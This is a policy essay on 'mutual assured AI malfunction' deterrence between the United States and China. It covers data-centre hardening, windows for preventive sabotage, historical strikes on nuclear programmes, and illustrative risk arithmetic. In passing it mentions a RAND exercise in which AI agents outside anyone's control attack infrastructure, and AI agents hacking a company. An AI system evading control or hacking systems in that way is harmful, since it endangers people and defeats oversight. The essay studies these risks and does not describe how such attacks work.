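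The United States announced in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, and the treaty ended the following June, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*. No first strike followed. American defences have remained far too weak to stop a large Russian attack, so the balance survived limited protection.

### What is the AI equivalent of a city?

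Under MAIM, the AI project plays the role that cities play in nuclear deterrence, and the hackers, agents and missiles that could disable it play the role of the retaliatory force. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat hardening an AI project as the equivalent of missile defence, and warn that even rumours of hardening could frighten a rival.

The comparison is imperfect because a city is not itself a threat. Destroying Chicago would not have made the Soviet Union any safer, but destroying an AI project might remove the danger that the attacker fears. An exposed project therefore gives rivals a reason for preventive attack that an exposed city did not.

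An AI project can also be part of a country's retaliatory force, if the country's armed forces rely on models that run on the same chips used for training. Wohlstetter's reasoning would then support protecting the data centre that houses those chips, as Mazarr proposes.

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, found that stability depended more on the types of nuclear forces and how countries based them than on how many weapons they had. Cutting the number alone could make a first strike more tempting. Something similar probably holds for AI. A cap on the number of data centres would do little for stability if military systems shared a building with the project that rivals feared.

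A government could instead run its military AI at separate, well-protected sites and leave its largest training projects exposed. This would be the closest AI equivalent of the nuclear bargain, but rivals would need a way to check that nobody was training a superintelligence at the protected sites.

### Four combinations

Whether a state gains by attacking first depends on how well protected the AI projects are and on whether each side's means of sabotage would survive if the other attacked first.

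| | Means of sabotage survive a first move | Means of sabotage do not survive |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposed projects** | The victim can sabotage the attacker's project in return, so going first gains little | Whoever goes first can wreck the other's project and keep its own |
| **Protected projects** | Sabotage achieves little, so states must race, bargain or threaten something else | The leader can finish its project whatever its rival does |

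MAIM requires AI projects that are exposed to sabotage and means of sabotage that survive an attack. In the earlier game between two AI powers, each state scored −6 if both struck. If the victim can always strike back, any attack leaves both states at −6. Striking therefore always scores −6, while waiting scores 0 if the rival also waits and −6 if it attacks, so waiting is better unless the rival is certain to attack. A state also has time to check doubtful intelligence, because sabotage will still work later. But the threat of retaliatory sabotage restrains only states with valuable AI projects of their own, so it does little to deter a country such as Russia.

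The pressure to go first is strongest when projects are exposed and a first move can destroy the other side's means of sabotage, because the state that strikes first would then escape most of the retaliation. If this raises the score for striking alone from −3 to −1 and the other original numbers stay the same, the probability of a rival attack at which a state should strike falls from about 43 per cent to 20 per cent. Wohlstetter, like Schelling, compared this kind of situation to a Western gun duel.

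Means of sabotage may be easier to destroy than nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state could spy on most AI companies with only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program. A spy who relies on such a flaw loses access as soon as someone fixes it, and a routine update could fix it even if the developer never learned of the spying.

A leading AI could do the same much more thoroughly by searching its developer's systems for flaws, picking out disloyal employees, and perhaps breaking into a rival's military networks. If a superintelligence could block any attack, as Mazarr points out, a rival has a reason to sabotage the project before the AI is good enough to stop it, and the rival would not know when that would be. A developer that was only trying to keep out criminals could therefore make its rival think it would soon lose its last chance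 to act.

If both sides' AI projects are protected and their means of attack would survive a first strike, neither side gains much by striking, because the strike would achieve little and the victim could respond. Resilient Equilibrium and Rideout both aim for something like this. Such a balance should be fairly calm if falling behind is tolerable, as Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence suggests. But a state might expect its rival's superintelligence to disarm it. That state would still have its missiles, but it could not stop the rival's project with a limited strike.

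If the leader could protect its project and also disable every weapon its rival might use, the balance would end. The rival would have to act before the leader could do both, or accept whatever terms the leader offered.

### The window before protection is finished

Protection takes time to build, and a rival can see much of the work. In 2012, as Iran moved uranium enrichment into a bunker under a mountain at Fordow, the Israeli defence minister, Ehud Barak, argued that it was approaching a "zone of immunity" in which Israel might be unable to stop the programme by force. Israel did not attack then, so the prospect of losing the chance does not make an attack inevitable, but it gave those who favoured an attack a reason to act soon.

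A large underground data centre would create the same kind of window. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that rivals could sabotage it during its long construction, or threaten other targets to stop the project before it went online.

A simple calculation shows how much protection would give a state reason to attack early. Suppose a state sees a 30 per cent chance that a rival's project will become a grave danger and cause it a loss of 100. Sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of working today, but would bring reprisals and isolation that amount to a loss of 20. If the state waits, it will learn whether the danger is real and can decide then.

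Attacking now has an expected loss of 26, with 20 from reprisals and 6 from the chance that the attack fails against a project that really is dangerous. The expected loss from waiting depends on how well sabotage would work later.

| Chance that sabotage works later | Expected loss from waiting | Expected loss from attacking now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12 | 26 | Wait |
| 60% | 18 | 26 | Wait |
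| 10% | 30 | 26 | Attack now |

In the last row, a later attack would not be worth making, so a state that waits accepts a 30 per cent chance of losing 100. Attacking now becomes the better choice when a later attack's chance of success falls below one third. In this example, the rival therefore has a reason to attack early if protection will be nearly complete, but not if it will be moderate.

Other changes could remove the motive to attack even when near-complete protection was on the way. If inspections convinced the state that the chance of danger was below 25 per cent, it would do better to wait. It would also wait if the harm from reprisals exceeded 24, as it might if there were a serious risk of nuclear war. But the calculation assumes that the state would recognise the danger in time, which is doubtful because a rival's progress is hard to judge. A state that expected to miss the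 signs would have more reason to attack early, even if the project stayed exposed.

The timing of protection matters for the same reason. Hardening a data centre gives rivals little cause to attack if nobody yet thinks the site could produce a superintelligence. The same work is much more provocative if it starts during a race, after the developer has announced that its AI is doing most of the research. A government that wants the kind of protection Mazarr recommends would therefore do better to begin early.

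The ABM Treaty addressed a similar window by banning any "base" for a nationwide missile defence, which the State Department said included radars that could support one. Because large radars took years to build, banning them kept either side from secretly preparing most of a defence and then finishing it quickly. An AI agreement could similarly restrict the parts of a fortified data centre that take longest to build, such as huge underground halls with enough power and cooling for a leading project.

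### What protection costs

Hendrycks and colleagues say that underground data centres can take three to five times as long to build as ordinary ones, and that a superintelligence project could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. They cite no source for these figures. They add that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling a small bunker, and that a developer who later needed ten times as many chips would find it very hard to enlarge the site.

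Existing bunkers are a poor guide to what such a project would cost. Semafor's *Corporations dig deeper using bunkers to secure data* reported in 2025 that a Kansas builder had priced an underground data centre with executive offices for a cryptocurrency company at $64 million. The budget Hendrycks and colleagues envisage is thousands of times larger.

Physical attacks have since become a more practical concern for the industry. Drones struck several facilities belonging to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, and interest in underground sites rose. But *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) still describes such sites as an expensive, specialised niche.

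Delay is probably a greater obstacle than construction costs. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or over 5 per cent of its value. If an ordinary data centre takes two years to build, tripling the construction time would add four years. For a one-gigawatt site, the Carnegie figure would then imply a loss of about $20 billion, assuming that losses grow in proportion to size and delay. A superpower could afford that, but the four-year delay would far exceed the American lead in the race, which Pimpale put at about seven months.

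A developer could reduce the delay by continuing to use its ordinary data centres while it built a protected one. But its best work would then remain exposed throughout construction, when its rival had the most reason to attack.

Dispersal can be cheaper than burial, but Wohlstetter doubted it would be enough alone. A squadron of heavy bombers cost about half a billion dollars over five years, and one Soviet missile costing perhaps $16 million might destroy it. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he thought the attacker still had a cost advantage of at least ten to one. AI companies face a similar problem because each large data centre puts many expensive chips in one place.

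Developers can now disperse some of their computing through distributed training, in which chips at several sites work on one model. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across more than one data centre, and in 2025 Microsoft linked large sites in Wisconsin and Georgia for AI training. A developer with several linked sites might keep working after losing one, but all of them are still visible to satellites.

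Hiding a project would require splitting it across much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten found that data centres become easy to spot at about 10 megawatts, so replacing a one-gigawatt site would take more than 100 sites below that size. The chips would lose time exchanging results over long distances, and each site would need staff who might reveal the project.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that leading projects will eventually not need huge data centres, partly because of progress in distributed computing, but this was still a forecast in 2026. The Carnegie Endowment found that a data centre's profits depend most on how quickly it gets electricity, so companies have a strong commercial reason to build wherever power is available soonest, even if the site is easy to attack.

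### If only missiles remain

Digital security could improve much faster than physical protection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect the leading projects to receive far better security as the stakes rise. A developer might also use large numbers of AIs to find and fix flaws in its software. If such measures stopped both hackers and human saboteurs, only the threat of missiles would remain, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider that situation dangerously unstable.

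In one scenario, a state wrongly believes that its rival is training the most advanced AI yet in a particular data centre, perhaps because the rival has started hiding its work. Better security has blocked quieter ways to interfere, so the state considers firing missiles at the building and risking nuclear war. The same mistake would have been survivable if the quieter options had still been available.

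The balance could fail before security was perfect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it might fail even if just some rivals lost the ability to sabotage a project, or if their attacks no longer did enough damage. They add that cyberattacks have rarely caused severe damage to chosen targets, even in wars involving countries with strong cyber forces. For a country with weaker hackers, missiles may already be the only reliable way to stop a large project.

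AI will help attackers as well as defenders, so the options short of missiles may keep working. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, which showed that AI systems could already break into a technology company. But the hack is weak evidence of how they would fare against a secret government project with its own AI defenders. The better cyberattacks that Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop would also push AI developers to fix their security weaknesses sooner.

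### Keeping out thieves without alarming rivals

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* pointed out that a balance based on sabotage needs security that stops terrorists but not rival states. A developer can manage this fairly easily with physical security. Guards, fences and defences against small drones would keep out most terrorists but do little against a superpower's missiles, so a rival could still threaten to strike.

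Computer security is harder to apply selectively, because an update that shuts out a criminal gang may also shut out a foreign intelligence service. But a thief has to copy a very large file out of the building to steal a model, so a developer can make theft much harder by limiting how much data may leave. That limit would not stop a foreign state from interfering with the power supply or the cooling. Developers could therefore protect models much better against theft and still leave rivals some means of sabotage, though the remaining means would be more visible and dangerous.

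A country that can steal the leading model may also feel safer and has less need to destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of either stealing their rivals' best models or disrupting their development. The United States has good reasons to stop Russia from stealing its models, but it should expect Russia to become more anxious as these efforts succeed. Inspections could give Russia some of the information its spies could no longer get, but not the models themselves.

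A rival will also judge protection by the policies that accompany it. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) recommends building a new data centre with security designed in from the start, while also running operations to disrupt adversaries' projects from the outset. Wohlstetter's warning about defences applies here, since the rival would see a country protecting its own project while attacking everyone else's. The same security would be less alarming if foreign inspectors could visit the project.

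A state that hides its AI facilities will find it harder to reassure rivals than one that protects them openly. The ABM Treaty let each superpower keep some defences but forbade deliberately hiding them from the other's satellites. A similar rule for AI would let states secure their facilities heavily but forbid secret sites. It would rule out the part of Mazarr's programme that involves hiding facilities, but it would make rivals less likely to mistake ordinary security for a secret bid for dominance.

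Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches, which could let several states stop a dangerous project together. A developer could then fix every flaw it found without removing the only limited means its rivals had of stopping the project. Terrorists might try to use the switch, and the host country might disconnect it in a crisis. But if the switch constantly reported that it was working, the other states would be warned promptly when the reports stopped. A spy who loses access to a network, by contrast, may not know whether the developer is racing or has just updated its software.

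## Would strikes work, and would they stay limited?

No state is publicly known to have attacked a rival's AI project to keep it from reaching superintelligence. The closest evidence is how often fear of attack has led to war and what happened when states struck each other's nuclear programmes.

### How often fear of attack starts a war

In his 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, the political scientist Dan Reiter examined the wars between states since 1816 and found only three that were preemptive. A Carnegie Council essay lists them as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea, and the Six Day War of 1967.

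Reiter's explanation is largely political. A state that strikes first looks like the aggressor and may lose allies. In October 1973 Israel's prime minister, Golda Meir, learned that Egypt and Syria were about to attack but decided against striking first because Israel would need American help. The Carnegie Council essay adds that leaders are rarely certain whether a rival's preparations are aggressive or defensive, so they seldom have firm grounds for preemption.

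Even Reiter's count of three preemptive wars may be too high, since Levy reads German thinking in 1914 as preventive. But a low count is only mildly reassuring, because it shows that few wars began with preemption without showing how often a crisis leads to war when both sides would gain by going first. To estimate that risk, Reiter would also have needed to count the crises of this kind that ended peacefully. Three wars in six such crises would make them extremely dangerous, whereas three in 300 would mean that only 1 per cent led to war.

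Preventive wars seem to be much more common than preemptive ones. Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, estimates that 29 per cent of the 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997, or about 23, were preemptive or preventive. He counts a war as one of the two if a state content with the status quo attacked a state that his databases label as wanting to change it. This rule is rough, because a contented state might also attack to punish a rival. It also cannot separate preemption from prevention, because the databases do not record how imminent a threat was. But if Reiter's count of preemptive wars is about right, nearly all of Lindley's 23 wars were preventive.

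Lindley finds that these attackers had less than half the power of the states they attacked, which he takes as a sign of desperation. In earlier work, he and Ryan Schildkraut found that states starting wars of any kind won 73 per cent of them in the nineteenth century but only 33 per cent after 1945.

A bargaining model in *Unfair Fights* suggests that preventive conflict is more likely when two states begin very unequal in power, and that a rising state catching up with its rival is not especially dangerous. That is encouraging for the United States and China today, but it would be less so if AI put one of them far ahead. Burdette and Demelash think that is also when a state would be most tempted to protect a monopoly.

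### Which nuclear programmes came under attack

Attacks on nuclear programmes resemble the sabotage of AI more closely than whole wars do, because the attacker wants to stop a technology rather than conquer a country. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) was the first large statistical study of these attacks. Its dataset covers 1941 to 2000 and includes cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but held back, which made it possible to compare those governments with the ones that went ahead.

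They found that states were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, a country they had already fought, one with a highly authoritarian government, or one whose foreign policy interests differed sharply from their own. All three make a government more afraid of what the other country would do with the bomb. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, contrasts these cases with Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was slow to consider normal relations with Israel. The two countries had never fought a major war, and Israel did not attack Algeria's nuclear plants. Democracies such as Australia, Britain, France and India also considered or built the bomb, but every non-nuclear state that was attacked was undemocratic.

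China fits this profile as a target for the United States. The two countries fought in Korea, China is authoritarian, and their interests often conflict. The United States fits it less well as a target for China, because it is a democracy. The United States is ahead in AI, so China has more reason to fear falling behind, but there are fewer precedents for attacking a target like the United States. With so few attacks on record, that is weak evidence that China would hold back.

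Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, thought an attack on Iran less likely than the press implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with it, and partly because Iran had spread out its facilities. Israel and the United States did attack in June 2025, the year after Israel and Iran began striking each other's territory directly. This fits the finding that past violence makes an attack more likely, but scattering the facilities deterred an attack less than Fuhrmann and Kreps expected.

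Lists of attacks probably leave out much sabotage. Horschig introduces a newer dataset covering 1942 to 2023 in *Turning a Blind Eye* and finds that preventive attacks on nuclear programmes have become more common overall. She notes that few countries openly admit to such attacks. An operation that failed unnoticed may never enter a dataset, which would make sabotage look more effective than it is.

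### What the attacks achieved

Fuhrmann and Kreps also studied the effects of 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because bombs often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. Reiter (2006), in *Preventive War and Its Alternatives*, is more pessimistic, concluding that preventive attacks have generally failed to delay the spread of such weapons.

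The best-known cases differ a great deal in what the attacker gained and what the victim did in return.

| Attack | Target | Effect on the programme | Armed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied bombing in Norway, 1943 | Germany's only source of heavy water | Production fell back by a few months | The countries were already at war |
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | The Osirak reactor | Israel destroyed it, but the effect on Iraq's pursuit of a bomb is disputed | None at the time |
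| Israel on Syria, 2007 | An unfinished reactor at al Kibar | Syria did not rebuild it | None |
| Stuxnet on Iran, discovered in 2010 | Centrifuges at Natanz | Estimates range from very little delay to about two years | None, though cyberattacks on American banks followed |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Several nuclear sites, scientists and military commanders | Early American estimates ranged from months to two years | Missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar |
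| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2026 | Iran's leaders, armed forces and nuclear sites | Still uncertain | Missiles and drones across the region |

Israel had an unusually simple task when it struck Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, because each country had concentrated its work at one main site and neither was close to having a bomb. For Iran, Fuhrmann listed six facilities that an attacker would probably have to destroy. If each attack had a 90 per cent chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that all six would succeed would be about 53 per cent. If there was also a one in four chance of a secret seventh site, the attacker's chance of destroying everything would fall to about 40 per cent.

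An AI programme could resemble either Iraq's nuclear programme or Iran's, depending on what the attacker wants to stop. A single training run may depend on one group of buildings, so one strike could interrupt it. A national AI industry is more like Iran's programme because it is spread across many sites. Mazarr and his colleagues count hundreds in each country. Developers can also keep copies of a model in several places, which nobody can do with a reactor.

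Short delays matter more in AI, however. Losing three months would make little difference to a ten-year bomb programme, but it would use up almost half of the lead that pimpale attributes to American models.

### Did the raid on Osirak backfire?

Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced several nuclear bombs. Fuhrmann and Kreps think the raid also helped indirectly, because it stigmatised Iraq's nuclear programme, and France, the programme's critical supplier, refused to help afterwards.

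The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer thinks the raid made the danger worse. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (International Security, 2011), she writes that Iraq wanted Osirak to give it the know-how it would need if it later acquired a more suitable reactor that inspectors did not monitor, and did not intend to make plutonium for bombs at Osirak itself. The raid set off a much more focused and determined effort to get nuclear weapons, and by the Gulf War of 1991 Iraq was on the verge of being able to build them.

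Both accounts may be right. The raid could have closed off one route to the bomb and also convinced Saddam Hussein to pursue another route harder. Nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the raid. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of that decade, which was itself a strong reason to want a bomb.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how far a programme has advanced. A country with little nuclear equipment may decide that rebuilding would cost too much. A country that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and its elites have more at stake in continuing, so an attack may speed up the programme. The United States and China are both advanced in AI, and each has companies and officials with a great deal at stake. An attack on a commercial data centre might persuade a government that had left AI to private firms to begin a secret programme of its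 own.

This fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding that the attacks that delayed a nuclear programme came well before the danger was imminent, when international law offers the least justification. A government that sabotaged AI projects early would likewise have a better chance of success but little evidence that the projects were dangerous.

Attacks can also leave the attacker knowing less than before. Braut-Hegghammer warns that they can drive a programme underground while giving the rest of the world a false sense of security. After the strikes of June 2025, President Trump said Iran's main enrichment sites had been "completely and totally obliterated", but international inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The next campaign began about eight months later. An attack on an AI project could create the same uncertainty if the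 victim stopped publishing its work and moved copies of its models to places its rivals did not know about.

### How victims responded

Stuxnet is the closest historical match to the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder. The worm made Iranian centrifuges break down while operators' screens showed nothing wrong, and for some time engineers did not know the cause. It modestly delayed Iran's nuclear program without starting a war. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on American banks, which many analysts saw as partly retaliation for Stuxnet.

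Secrecy also helped keep the raid on Syria from escalating. Israel did not publicly admit to it until 2018, so Syria could avoid retaliating without openly accepting defeat. Syria bulldozed what remained of the reactor, and few foreign leaders condemned Israel. An AI company might also keep quiet about sabotage to avoid alarming investors and customers.

Iran's response in June 2025 was larger but still fairly controlled. It fired missiles at Israel throughout the twelve-day war, but it gave warning of its attack on the American base in Qatar, which killed nobody. Both sides then accepted a ceasefire. In February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked on a much larger scale and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran then attacked Israel and the Gulf states that hosted American forces. A government that believes its survival is at stake has less reason to limit its response,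 and Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to believe that superintelligence puts their survival at stake.

### The data centres hit in March 2026

Iran's response in 2026 reached the AI industry. In early March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed close enough to one in Bahrain to damage it. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures, and water damage from firefighting. Cloud companies build separate groups of data centres in a region so that one can take over if another fails, but the attack seriously impaired two of Amazon's three groups in the Emirates at once. Amazon warned that recovery would take a long time and urged customers to move their work to other regions.

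The attack confirmed that fairly cheap weapons can disable an ordinary data centre. It also showed that spare capacity protects less against attackers than against accidents, because an attacker can choose to hit several sites at once.

The damage to Amazon's cloud sites in the Gulf is much weaker evidence about a leading AI project. These were commercial sites serving many customers, who could move at least some of their work elsewhere. A developer whose largest training run depended on one enormous site might have nowhere to move it, so the same damage could set it back more. But a government that regarded the project as vital would probably defend it better than Amazon could defend its sites.

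The strikes also don't show how a superpower would react to a surprise attack on data centres in its own territory. The buildings belonged to Amazon, an American company, but they were in other countries, and the United States was already at war with Iran. An American president would face a very different decision if Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Virginia in peacetime.

### When the target has nuclear weapons

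Nearly all the states in this record lacked nuclear weapons when their programmes came under attack, which limits what we can infer from it about the United States and China.

The American debate about China in the early 1960s comes closer, because it involved the same two countries. President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force to delay it. According to Fuhrmann, the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs who would destroy key plants. The United States did neither, partly because officials thought the military consequences would be too severe. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers concluded that they preferred a Chinese test to an unprovoked American attack, and China tested a bomb the next month. Washington has far more reason to hold back now that China can retaliate with nuclear weapons. But few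 American officials in 1964 thought a Chinese bomb would let China dominate the United States, which is what many people fear from superintelligence.

States have considered attacking nuclear-armed rivals too. Some members of the American elite called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities during the border crisis of 1969, but neither country attacked. Libya wanted to strike Israel's nuclear plant at Dimona after the Osirak raid but could not interest Iraq or the Soviet Union in helping. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona in 1991 and missed.

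Nuclear weapons have not protected their owners from every attack. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones hidden in lorries to destroy several Russian long-range bombers, including some nuclear-capable models, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike. A limited attack on a nuclear power's most valuable equipment can therefore stay limited. But Russia had already been fighting Ukraine for more than three years, so the raid was a smaller escalation than it would have been in peacetime, and Ukraine could not threaten Russia's survival.

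Researchers disagree about how much fear of retaliation restrains attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither expected military retaliation nor expected international condemnation explained well which states attacked nuclear programmes. States accepted serious consequences when they felt threatened enough. Yet records of individual decisions show that leaders worried about these consequences. India called off an attack on a Pakistani enrichment plant in the 1980s partly because officials feared condemnation. In 2007 George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because he expected "severe blowback".

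The statistical result may be weak evidence about nuclear retaliation, since the states in that part of the study could not threaten it. A government might accept missile strikes on its bases to stop a programme it feared, but still refuse to risk a nuclear attack on its cities. Even so, the finding is a reason not to assume that deterrence will hold automatically, because advanced AI could inspire more fear than any programme in the dataset did.

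The 1994 crisis over North Korea gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's hope that threatening force can lead to inspections. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said the United States had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the North Korean programme. The two countries instead reached a bargain, the Agreed Framework, which held for several years before collapsing. The threat may have helped, but North Korea also received promises of fuel and reactors. MAIM's supporters would probably need to offer something comparable.

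### What ordinary people would support

For a 2013 article, the political scientists Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in the United States and Britain whether they would support attacking the nuclear sites of a country that was developing nuclear weapons. They varied the details of the scenario at random to isolate the effect of each one. Support was clearly lower when the country was a democracy, mostly because people found democracies less threatening and thought attacking them was more immoral.

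This is some evidence that the type of government itself, and not just something correlated with it, changes how people judge a strike. An American president might therefore find it easier to win support for attacking a Chinese AI project than for attacking a British one. But survey respondents risk nothing, and a government that corrupts a training run in secret does not need the public's approval. Many people might also see a data centre as less threatening than a bomb factory.

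American history offers little guidance on how much that approval matters. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a paper released by the American Defense Department, contrasts President Carter's view that Americans have a tradition of never starting wars with the historian John Gaddis's view that they have often started them when facing threats. Chinese planners could find support for either view.

### Rehearsing a crisis

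Exercises can put officials in situations that have never occurred. In 2025 Predd and colleagues at RAND ran their *Robot Insurgency* scenario four times, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts. Each group played the president's top national security advisers for two hours.

The scenario began with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

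Before participants knew who was responsible, they wanted very different responses depending on whom they suspected. If it was China, they thought the attack was an act of war and wanted to respond forcefully enough to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was an AI acting alone, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and cooperate closely with it at the same time.

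Uncertainty about whether more attacks were coming also made participants lean towards stronger responses and preventive action, even if those were themselves disruptive.

These discussions suggest one way sabotage could escalate. The victim might take the attack as the start of a wider war and send forces to Taiwan, instead of sabotaging the attacker's AI project in return, as MAIM's supporters would hope. The danger would be greatest if the sabotage coincided with a crisis there or accidentally killed people.

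The parallel is loose, however, because the attack in the exercise was much more violent than corrupting a training run. No team played China, so participants could not see how Beijing would interpret an American mobilisation. The organisers also changed the scenario slightly between runs and recorded discussions rather than testing a prediction. Four such sessions can show which mistakes officials might make, but not how often. The participants also did not have to decide whether to attack a Chinese AI project, a decision that would have been closer to the exercise Stokes proposed.

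RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) addresses sabotage directly with a mathematical model in which the United States and China are two players choosing how to compete. In the simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other. Later versions add powerful new weapons made possible by AGI, repeated rounds of play, and the option of a preemptive strike. Each addition makes competition more intense and the situation less stable.

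Repetition often makes cooperation easier in a prisoner's dilemma, because each player can punish cheating in the next round. It helps less if one player might win so decisively that there is no next round, as many people fear could happen with superintelligence.

A model like this can derive sabotage from certain payoffs, but it cannot establish that Washington and Beijing have those payoffs. The model predicts sabotage, yet most governments that feared a rival's weapons programme never attacked it. Leaders may have seen risks that a simple game leaves out, such as losing allies or failing in the attack. They also had time to reconsider, and often found that they could tolerate what they had feared, as with China, which has now had nuclear weapons for more than sixty years.

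## When is a fragile balance better than none?

In 1964 American officials knew that China would soon test a bomb if they left its nuclear programme alone. It is much less clear what would happen between the United States and China without MAIM. A standing threat of sabotage looks reckless if the alternative is a calm rivalry over technology, but fairly sensible if the two countries are going to sabotage each other anyway.

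### What would happen without MAIM?

Hendrycks and Khoja think many critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring. In their view, rational states cannot avoid escalation without cooperative measures, so they would compare MAIM with a world where governments prepare the same attacks in secret, without red lines or an agreed escalation ladder.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues warn that the doctrine would lock in a mutual threat to start a war over ambiguous conditions. Mazarr sees little sign that either government is considering such attacks now, so he expects the doctrine to create much of the danger it is meant to manage.

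Each side may be right about a different time. Washington has let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China, so it is probably not preparing to bomb Chinese data centres. But if a Chinese laboratory began an intelligence recursion, Washington might change its mind within weeks, and it would have no agreed red lines to guide it. Declaring the doctrine early would add some danger now in the hope of preventing more later.

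Some parts of MAIM would be useful even without the threat of sabotage. Talks about red lines, a channel for reporting incidents, and inspections would make a sudden crisis safer. A government could pursue these without mentioning sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that this would achieve much. They think states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that deterrence supplies one.

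The doctrine might also change what governments believe. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the strategy of the same name, Frelinger says that some fears about AGI are self-induced. If the United States announced that a rival's superintelligence would threaten its survival, Chinese leaders who had not seen an American superintelligence as a threat to China's survival might start to. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that this belief is correct and that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones. If they are right, the United States would gain little by staying silent.

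Nobody has measured how likely governments are to attack without such a doctrine. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for exploring when competitors would turn to cyberattacks or military force and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect that choice. Researchers can use early plays of such a game to form hypotheses, but not to estimate the yearly probability of war.

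### Adding up the risks

Whether a fragile balance is better than none depends heavily on the baseline, as some invented probabilities illustrate. Suppose an open race carries a 5 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe each year. Suppose also that a fragile balance slows the race and cuts that risk to 3 per cent, but adds a 2 per cent yearly risk of war.

| | Each year | Over 5 years | Over 30 years |
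|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe in an open race | 5% | 23% | 79% |
| AI catastrophe under a fragile balance | 3% | 14% | 60% |
| War caused by the fragile balance | 2% | 10% | 45% |

Over five years, the balance lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 8.5 percentage points but adds a 9.6 per cent risk of war. It is therefore better than the open race only if a war would be less than about 90 per cent as bad as the catastrophe.

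Someone who fears that AI could cause human extinction would probably accept a fragile balance despite its risk of war, since even a terrible nuclear war would leave survivors, but someone who expects the worst AI accident to resemble a long power cut would not. The choice also depends heavily on what sort of war the balance would cause. A few missiles fired at remote data centres would do far less harm than a nuclear exchange, though they could lead to one.

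These figures assume that the open race carries no risk of war. If it carried a 1 per cent yearly risk, the balance would add only about 4.7 percentage points to the risk of war over five years, and would be better unless a war was more than 1.8 times as bad as the catastrophe. If the open race carried the same 2 per cent yearly risk as the balance, the balance would be better however bad a war was, because it would reduce the risk of catastrophe without increasing the risk of war. Hendrycks and Khoja think states are in this last situation.

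The case for the balance is weaker if sabotage threats may not slow the race. Delaney put the chance that MAIM works at about 25 per cent. If the balance has only that chance of lowering the catastrophe risk, but carries the war risk whether or not it works, its expected benefit over five years falls from 8.5 points to about 2.1. The balance would then be worthwhile only if a war were less than about 0.22 times as bad as the catastrophe.

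The annual risk of war might also not stay at 2 per cent. *Against racing to AGI* considered what would happen if better security left missiles as the only way to stop a project. If the annual risk began at 2 per cent and rose by one percentage point each year as quieter methods failed, the total risk over five years would be about 19 per cent, almost twice the figure in the table.

The longer a fragile balance lasts, the worse it compares with an open race, even if the yearly risks stay the same. Over thirty years, the balance carries a 45 per cent risk of war, and it is better than an equally long race only if a war is less than about 0.4 times as bad as the catastrophe. By then, the balance's 3 per cent yearly risk of catastrophe has led to many of the catastrophes that the race's 5 per cent risk would have caused sooner. A balance may therefore be tolerable for a while but not permanently.

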